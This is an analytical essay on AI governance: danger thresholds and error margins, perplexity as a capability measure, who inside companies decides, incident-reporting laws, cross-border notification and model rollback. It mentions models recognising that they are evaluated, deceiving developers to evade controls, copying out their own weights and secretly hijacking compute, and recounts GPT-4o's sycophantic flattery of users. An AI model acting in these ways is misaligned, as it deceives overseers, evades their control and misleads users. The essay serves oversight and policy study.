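|---|---|---|---|
| The danger level | 50% | 2% | none |
| 2 points below | 16% | 16% | 1.6 months |
| 4 points below | 2% | 50% | 3.2 months |

Allowing 2 points for error, as in the margin example, would therefore still miss about one such model in six. Allowing 4 points would catch nearly all of them, but half of the models 4 points below the danger level would also set off the alarm. Only better tests can reduce both missed models and false alarms. A developer could repeat a test to average out random variation, but this doesn't help if every attempt uses the same poor harness.

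The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed danger would do compared with a needless pause. If missing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most alarms at that level will be false. If the models that set off the alarm had an average 10% chance of being dangerous, nine alarms in ten would be false, and if each false alarm delayed the developer by two weeks, it would lose 18 weeks for every dangerous model it caught.

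These delays put a company at a real disadvantage, especially if competitors don't share them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". They said they make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company that expects to lose ground with every false alarm has a reason to require more evidence before acting than is safe.

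False alarms are easier to accept when the first response is less disruptive. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its security requirements, so researchers who met them could continue. A developer could respond to the first doubt with extra tests and tighter security, and stop work completely only if the evidence became stronger.

The trigger also stops being useful once every new model scores near the top of the tests, because the developer can't rule out danger for any of them and every model sets off the trigger. The developer then has to build harder tests or treat every new model as dangerous.

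### Compute, task scores or perplexity?

All of these calculations need something to measure. Compute is useful because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they can plan tests in advance. Outsiders may also be able to estimate it from spending on chips and electricity. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested international oversight for projects above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and raised the idea of limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Such a limit would cap the growth rate in the margin formula, which would let developers keep a smaller margin.

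Compute is a poor guide to capability when methods improve. If a better method gets the same performance from half the compute, a limit on compute alone will allow a much stronger model than intended. Anthropic tried to correct for this by using effective compute, but that requires estimating how much methods have improved.

Task scores measure the danger more directly, since they can show whether a model can break into a network. But they work only for skills somebody has thought to test, and even then models may become too capable for the tests to measure or perform better with a new harness.

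In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a third option. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. At each step, the model gives the actual next token some probability p. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, so a lower number means better prediction. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

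Pachocki published several values for OpenAI's models. The probabilities in the table are geometric averages calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
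| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last of these ranges, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them today. He proposes that companies agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for passing it is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman endorsed using perplexity with other evaluations, and proposed that permission to pass the first limit depend mainly on how well people can monitor the models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date.

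The margin formula suggests the first limit may already be close. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08. If companies treated 0.70 as the danger level and allowed for one more drop of that size, the warning trigger would be 0.78, before any allowance for response time or error. OpenAI's model, at 0.76, is already below that trigger.

The error allowance may also have to grow. Pachocki expects models in the next range to recognise more often that they are being trained or evaluated, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

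### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with his measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. A model that predicts the next token a little better may have a dangerous new skill or none at all, and a developer can't tell which from the score.

He also points out that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, so a warning trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed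 it.

The fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity. It can't reach zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.3, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the error that a model could still eliminate. If the floor is 0.6, the same drop removes 38%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, a fixed margin would give less protection as models improve.

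The choice of text matters too. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify those figures. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from the way it was measured. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

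Microsoft has shown that some comparisons between companies are possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and got 0.819. The scores are directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. If they divided it differently, the scores might not be comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with the values of −ln p adding up to 200, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities would be 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting the error per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference.

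Two people at METR welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus was less sure it was exactly right but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The experiments that linked sudden gains to training loss also support tracking perplexity, but both those experiments and Pachocki's values identify a level only after a model has passed it.

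A developer could use several measures together, scheduling tests by compute, treating an unusually large fall in perplexity as a reason to test more widely, and using task scores to judge a particular danger. thezvi suggests that companies publish their perplexity scores even if outsiders can't yet compare them, because the change from one model to the next within a company is informative by itself. A developer also needs to know that change to estimate the largest plausible step.

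### When companies move the line

A margin gives little protection if the company changes its rules when a model gets close. The best-known example is Anthropic's pledge to pause. Its original policy said its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped this commitment.

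Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when AI was advancing rapidly and competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. The company also says the new policy makes its plans and its view of the risks more transparent.

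thezvi accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, given that it was not going to keep the promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. This is a serious cost for the proposals of November 2026, because a shared limit works only if each company expects the others to respect it when doing so becomes expensive.

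In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), though no firm pledge required it to. This is evidence that a company may hold back without a fixed rule, but a competitor or government can't plan on Anthropic making the same decision next time.

OpenAI's rewriting of its framework raises the same suspicion, because it began after Astra neared the Critical level, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says it is tightening its safeguards, with more monitoring and earlier work on security and alignment. Its handling of Astra supports this, since two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it judged the model by the existing threshold and placed it at the highest level.

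Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, for example if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) makes some changes easier to check by preserving the original wording and target date of each safety roadmap goal the company has completed or significantly changed. A company could go further by applying a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train, so the model that prompted the change would still have to meet the old one.

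## Who decides, who must be told, and how quickly?

A threshold is useful only if somebody has the authority to act when a model reaches it. As a warning escalates, someone close to the model sees it first and may stop the work, specialists check it, an executive decides what happens next, and a board may overrule the executive. The company may then have to tell a government.

Each step in handling a warning adds to the response time. If five people or groups review a warning in turn and each takes two days, ten days pass before anyone starts building a safeguard.

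| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the work | OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, for likely breaches of critical security boundaries | 30 minutes to show the alarm is false |
| Check and recommend | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None stated, though it can treat a case as urgent |
| Decide | OpenAI's chief executive or a person they designate; Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer | None stated |
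| Overrule | OpenAI's board | None stated |
| Publish an analysis | Anthropic, for an internal model with significantly greater risks | 30 days |

The companies have set time limits for the first step and the last, but not for the decisions in between.

### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they "promptly" tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

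The policy doesn't normally require the board or the trust to agree, but it does when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway. Any company racing its competitors will find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require approval from people who don't run the company day to day.

The trust can also ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and if Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board.

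Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. They can decide without the group, so that the group cannot delay a decision by failing to reach a view. This also means the company's leaders can go ahead without hearing from their safety advisers. Those leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms.

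Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, written before OpenAI began its rewrite, the board may reverse a decision or require a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision, so the board may not hear of one in time to reverse it. In November 2026 OpenAI described the same group and committee, but wrote only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group.

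Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a corporate governance body decides on the general release of any model that has reached a critical capability level. It can approve release only if it finds that the company's safety case (its written argument that the model is safe enough) is adequate.

### Stop first, or decide by a fixed date

A sudden gain leaves no time for this whole process, so someone near the bottom of the escalation ladder needs the authority to stop the model before anyone has confirmed the danger. OpenAI has given some of this authority to a model that monitors each frontier model during training and can trigger a stop when it detects a problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

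The framework's own emergency procedure is slower. When a severe risk develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the advisory group to handle the report urgently, and the group's chair works with the company's leaders on an immediate reaction. Somebody still has to reach senior people and persuade them, possibly at night.

Suppose five people watch a model, and each independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any one of them can stop the model, the chance of a stop is 99%. If at least three must agree, it falls to 68%. But if each also has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a quiet week, they will stop the model needlessly in about 10% of quiet weeks when one person can act alone, and almost never when three must agree.

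These figures assume that the five people judge independently, but colleagues looking at the same screen may not. They still show why a developer should have different rules for stopping and restarting. One person should be able to stop a model, since a false alarm wastes only the time needed to check it. Restarting should require several people to agree, including someone who doesn't report to the team that wants the model back.

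Whoever stops the model should also save the logs and the exact model version, and record what they saw separately from what they think it means. Otherwise the first plausible explanation may become the official one before anyone has tested it.

A decision about a gradual gain is easy to postpone because nobody has to act today. OpenAI's advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research, and the framework doesn't limit how many times the group can ask. If a capability index passes its warning trigger in January and the group asks for another three months of research four times, it delays its decision by a year. At the normal pace, the index gains 15 points in that year, more than the 13.1-point margin in the earlier example.

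The remedy for delay is to set a date by which a named person must decide, and a default that applies if they don't. If the default is the stricter safeguards, people who want to go ahead gain nothing by delaying. Anthropic comes closest to this with its risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months and which must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds. However, Anthropic can still report that the answer is uncertain, as it nearly did in August, when its private estimate of the research speed-up was just under twofold.

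Under OpenAI's framework, the company starts preparing the safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before a formal finding. This is a good rule for a gradual gain because the response time then includes only the decision.

### What the law requires companies to report

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for later laws in the European Union, California and New York. These laws add a requirement to tell someone outside the company.

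| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
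| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

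The EU deadlines come from the Code, which companies sign voluntarily. The Act itself requires a report "without undue delay". The penalties differ far more than the deadlines do. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, while a $1 million penalty would hardly affect it.

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, a company that is slow to notice incidents will also be slow to report them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU and California rules, lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press as ways the company may hear of an incident. A response team then investigates, and OpenAI works out whether it must report the incident. These two steps need to overlap, because finding the root cause could easily take longer than five days.

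Most of these duties apply only after someone has been harmed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that all four kinds of serious incident in the EU AI Act require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In California, even the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property.

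This is a serious weakness, because the company that discovers a theft usually can't see what the thief does next. Gomez and Machado make the same point in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* about a model that helps someone build a weapon. The developer may have a record of the conversation but no way of knowing whether the person built anything. By the time anyone can prove harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

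Gomez and colleagues found one trigger that doesn't depend on harm. California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code arguably has a second such trigger, since its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company.

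Some triggers are also hard to apply quickly. To decide whether an incident infringed EU laws protecting fundamental rights, a company would have to identify the relevant laws and work out what counts as breaking each one. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses clear thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both.

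Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial companies, which use several moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a duration of more than 24 hours. Those rules also require companies to add together incidents with the same cause. SB 53 has no such provision, so many small incidents caused by one new capability could go unreported.

### A new capability is not an incident

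A gain in a model's capability, however large, doesn't by itself start any of the deadlines in the table. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, that finding alone started none of them, because it was neither a harm nor an incident.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act is the nearest thing to a capability trigger. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission therefore learns that a powerful model exists, but the rule is poor at flagging sudden gains, because the company doesn't have to send an additional notice if the model is unexpectedly good for its compute.

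Regular reports can also reveal a gain. Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Signatories of the EU's Code give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially. Such reports work reasonably well for gradual gains. After a sudden gain, however, a quarterly summary could arrive almost three months late, and a report at release would give no warning during internal use.

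Google DeepMind's 2025 framework goes further than the law in one respect, because a model's capability alone can trigger disclosure to the government. The framework states that the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. However, "aims to" does not commit the company to doing so, and the framework sets no deadline.

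OpenAI's proposed shared limit would also tie a duty to capability, by requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing it (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). But Infocom notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

A legal duty to report would be simple to add. The law could give a company 24 hours to send a short notice whenever it concludes that a model has crossed one of its own published thresholds, or that it can't rule this out. But companies write these thresholds themselves, so one that wanted to avoid sending notices could set them higher. A regulator would need to approve the thresholds or set some of its own.

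### What governments can order

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 of the AI Act it can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, so the Commission does not have to wait for a report from the company.

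Even so, these powers are better suited to gradual gains in capability. The Commission would normally gather evidence and may talk to the company before it orders anything. If a dangerous ability appeared overnight, the company would still have to make the first decision.

California's attorney general can sue for penalties, but SB 53 gives the state no power to take a model off the market. New York's attorney general can also sue a company that fails to report. These laws mainly help a state learn what has happened. Officials who wanted to stop a model would have to use other laws or persuade the company.

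The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could strengthen the upper steps of the ladder, since an auditor might tell a board something its executives had not. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so it doesn't let the government restrict a model that an auditor considers unsafe. The agency in Amodei's proposed law could do so by extending a new model's waiting period.

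### When should another country be told?

A model released in one country is usually available in many others within hours, so an incident may affect people whose government has no authority over the developer. Gomez and colleagues tried to work out which incidents one country should raise with others. They compared AI laws with the rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, aviation and finance, found 27 features that might matter, and reduced them to eight criteria. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time, and varied the details of the incidents to see what would change the result.

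An assessor works through the criteria in order, checking first whether AI was a cause and then whether the rules cover this kind of incident, since a country might exclude military uses, for example. The third criterion requires immediate escalation, even if nobody has shown that harm followed, when a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone has taken its weights, or when the developer has lost control of it.

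For other incidents, the assessor asks whether several of them share a cause and should count as one, and then rates the harm on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria are whether containing the incident requires other countries' help, whether permanent damage in one country will affect others, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere. An incident can lead to full escalation, a milder alert or no international response.

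| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; sexual deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a Russian-linked effort to plant false material in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
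| No international response | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for separate, obviously serious events in which AI played an identifiable part, such as the espionage campaign. The Moltbook case showed the value of counting near misses. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had occurred, but an attacker could have caused a great deal.

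The assessors dropped the ricin case at the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. If they had been wrong about that, they would have excluded an incident of the kind the third criterion is meant to catch.

Harm spread across many people was harder to judge. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour, but no single image would count as a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case by treating the images as one pattern. But they report that neither this case nor the psychological harm reached the required level in any single category of their scale. The scale has no rule for combining categories, so both cases depended partly on the assessors' judgement that the total harm was severe enough. Other assessors might have disagreed.

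The test is small, and the researchers applied their own criteria to incidents they had chosen and whose outcomes were already known. They acknowledge that other people might reach different answers, and they recommend exercises with governments and companies. An exercise with a new incident and a time limit would be a much better test of whether the criteria work in an emergency.

The approach Gomez and colleagues take to slow harms is also useful for gradual gains in capability. They suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and escalating when it changes abnormally, much as banks do with losses from fraud. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a company escalated whenever such harm existed, it would be in a permanent state of alarm, but it would never escalate if it waited for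 a single dramatic event. The cumulative sum described earlier would be one way to detect an abnormal change.

But the criteria, like the laws, cover incidents. A test that revealed a dangerous new ability wouldn't meet any of them unless the model had already used that ability or come close to using it. Gomez and colleagues leave risks found in testing before release to the developer, so another government would hear of a jump in capability only once the model was in use.

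### Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

Other fields require reports without waiting for harm. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox or of a new type of human influenza. For less familiar outbreaks, health officials ask whether the effects could be serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. It has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notice.

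These questions would suit a sudden gain in AI capability because people can answer them before knowing how bad things will become. If a model gained the ability to break into well-defended networks, that would be unusual and potentially serious, so people could quickly answer yes to two of them. California's standard deadline is 15 days, compared with three for the WHO.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents date from 1986, after radiation detected in Sweden alerted other countries to the Chernobyl disaster before the Soviet Union had announced it. A country must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any country that might be affected if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radiation that may cross a border in significant amounts.

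AI is harder to monitor from abroad than radiation. Swedish instruments could detect fallout from Chernobyl, but no instrument will detect that a laboratory in California has trained a model with a new ability. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early and that they have the least reason to report it. A legal duty to report is therefore more important for AI than for radiation. AI also has no international body with the WHO's role, so a government that wanted to send a warning would have to decide whom to contact.

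The United States and China have begun to fill part of this gap. Axios reported that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

However, the channel can carry only what the governments know. An American developer's report under SB 53 goes to a state office, which may pass it on to the federal government but doesn't have to. If the developer took its full 15 days to report, the channel might go unused for more than two weeks while Chinese officials investigated the attack on their own. A rule like Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, with a deadline in hours, would make the channel much more useful. Two governments also can't speak for the others an incident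 might affect.

### The case against wide reporting

One objection to broader reporting duties is that officials would receive too many reports to notice the important ones. Suppose ten developers each send 20 reports a month, and 12 of the year's 2,400 reports concern a serious danger. Only one report in 200 would be serious, and officials might soon stop reading them carefully.

Sorting the reports with a quick first check would leave officials fewer to examine closely. If the check caught 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, officials would have about 130 reports to examine each year, of which about one in 12 would be serious, and would miss roughly one serious case. A short list of events that always require a full report, such as the theft of model weights, would reduce the chance that the missed case was one of the worst.

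A report could also spread dangerous knowledge. A full account of how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat the attack, and a government office that collected many such accounts would attract spies. But a first warning doesn't need those details. A regulator can decide whether to act if it knows which model is involved, what kind of ability or incident the company has found, how sure the company is, and whether it has stopped the model. The people who must repair a software flaw need the technical description, and the public mainly needs to know whether a service is safe to use.

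Warnings could also expose commercial secrets. Their number and timing could show competitors how far a new model has progressed, and an explanation of a sudden gain might reveal the training method behind it. Anthropic made this argument for its redactions to METR's assessment. The argument is stronger against publishing a report than against sending it to a regulator in confidence. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Anthropic's own policy lets external reviewers see sensitive material in its risk reports, with only the redactions needed for legal reasons.

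A company may look less hard for problems if each one it finds brings a fine or bad publicity. Gomez and colleagues point out that aviation deals with this by investigating near misses without assigning blame. None of the binding AI rules they examined requires companies to report near misses. A regulator could protect companies that promptly report a dangerous ability and penalize those that hide one. That protection shouldn't cover harm the model causes, or a company could recklessly release a dangerous model and escape responsibility by reporting it on time.

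## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

A developer can restrict or withdraw any model that still runs on computers it controls, sometimes within hours. But it can't take back anything that has already left those computers, such as published weights or an answer that a user has saved. A rollback is therefore most useful early, and it disrupts users least when an older model is ready as a replacement.

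### From blocking one user to withdrawing the model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways of restricting a released model into five groups. A developer can limit who uses the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, or withdraw it completely.

Blocking particular users is the mildest measure. It takes effect as soon as the developer identifies the account, and hurts almost nobody else. But a blocked person can open a new account, and the developer may not be able to identify people who reach the model through another company's app. An allowlist, which admits only approved users, is stricter. It keeps out attackers the developer hasn't noticed, but it also keeps out every harmless user who isn't on the list.

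A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can make in an hour or a day, and the developer can change it quickly. If a propaganda campaign needs 100,000 requests, lowering the limit from 1,000 an hour to 50 extends the campaign from about four days to 83. But an attacker with 20 accounts could restore the old pace, and a rate limit doesn't prevent a single request for a weapon design. Lower limits also do the most harm to businesses that use the model heavily.

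A cap can also reverse a sudden gain that didn't come from a new model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit. AI agents that used to hit the limit several minutes into each hour can now keep working, and people soon use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers such as emergency services.

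Limits on features are more precise. The developer can filter dangerous answers, limit how much text the model can handle, stop users from training their own versions, or restrict what the model does without human approval. Tightening an existing filter is quick, but a new one needs training and tests. Training the model to stop giving dangerous answers also takes time, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a common method steers the model away from such answers without removing its ability to give them.

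Filters mostly hurt people whose harmless requests look suspicious. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, so the developer also needs to block users who keep trying.

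The developer can also restrict what people use the model for. It might ban the model from high-stakes work, offer only narrow versions built for one job, or cut off tools such as web browsing. It can switch off its own tools immediately, but to enforce a ban it has to know how customers are using the model. These restrictions hurt customers whose products depend on the forbidden use.

Full withdrawal, the strongest measure, stops all use through the developer's service, even if nobody yet understands the fault. O'Brien and colleagues also include powering off the computers, destroying the model, and banning its return until independent reviewers approve. Withdrawal hurts every user, and in some industries a sudden loss of service could cost lives. Customers may also leave for a less careful competitor.

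Developers can combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, the developer could keep that model running for critical customers and move everyone else to an older one until the problem was fixed.

### What must be ready beforehand

A developer can return users to the last accepted version only if it can still run that version. It must therefore keep the weights together with the instructions, filters and other software that the model had when it passed its safety review. Developers regularly retire old models. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces (2026), Anthropic was due to retire Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, after which requests to them would return errors instead of passing to another model. Anthropic had newer models to offer, but a developer that needed to go back several versions might no longer be able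 to run the right one.

A developer also needs enough computers to serve the older model. If the new version handles 70% of requests and the old one 30%, withdrawing the new version more than triples the load on the old. The computers that ran the new model can take the extra requests once staff have loaded the old model onto them and checked that it runs properly. The developer can rehearse this switch with a small share of its traffic.

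Customers who rely on the new version need a fallback too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an older model, ordinary software or human staff, depending on the work. Contracts should let the developer restrict the model in an emergency, and any guarantee of continuous service should include an exception for this, so that the developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. These terms may protect the developer from a lawsuit, but a customer such as a hospital still needs to set up its backup in advance. When something goes wrong, the developer should contact safety-critical customers first.

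A model is easier to withdraw when few products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once other businesses have built on it. Among other measures, they suggest a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

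### Why a gradual gain is harder to reverse

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model every two months. The latest version scores 100 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer believes it must roll back to a version that scores 90 or below. The table compares a model that stayed at 80 until its latest version with one that gained 2 points in every version.

| Versions withdrawn | Score after a jump | Score after a gradual rise | Improvements lost |
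|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | None |
| 1 | 80 | 98 | 2 months |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 6 months |
| 5 | 80 | 90 | 10 months |

After the jump, returning to the last accepted version solves the problem, and that version is easy to identify, but after the gradual rise no version is clearly the wrong one. Each differs from its neighbour by 2 points, which may be less than the error in the test, and going back one step changes almost nothing. Going back five steps removes ten months of improvements, including any better defences against misuse. Competitors may also have reached the same level by then, so attackers could simply switch to a competitor's model.

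After a gradual gain, the developer will often do better to keep the current version, restrict the dangerous skill and hold back further upgrades than to roll back. If it must roll back, it can return to the last version that had a full safety assessment. That version may be quite old, but choosing it in advance avoids an argument over which small step went too far.

If a sudden gain came from a better harness, the older model may be just as dangerous with that harness, so the developer has to withdraw the harness instead, if it controls it. O'Brien and colleagues advise withdrawing earlier versions of a model too when it isn't clear that they are safe. In one of their scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and doesn't bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same tendency.

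### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update changed the model's behaviour rather than increasing its capability, but the steps for withdrawing it were the same as for a capability gain.

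OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but the trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that it was slightly off.

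OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored how people used the update over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that there was a problem. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

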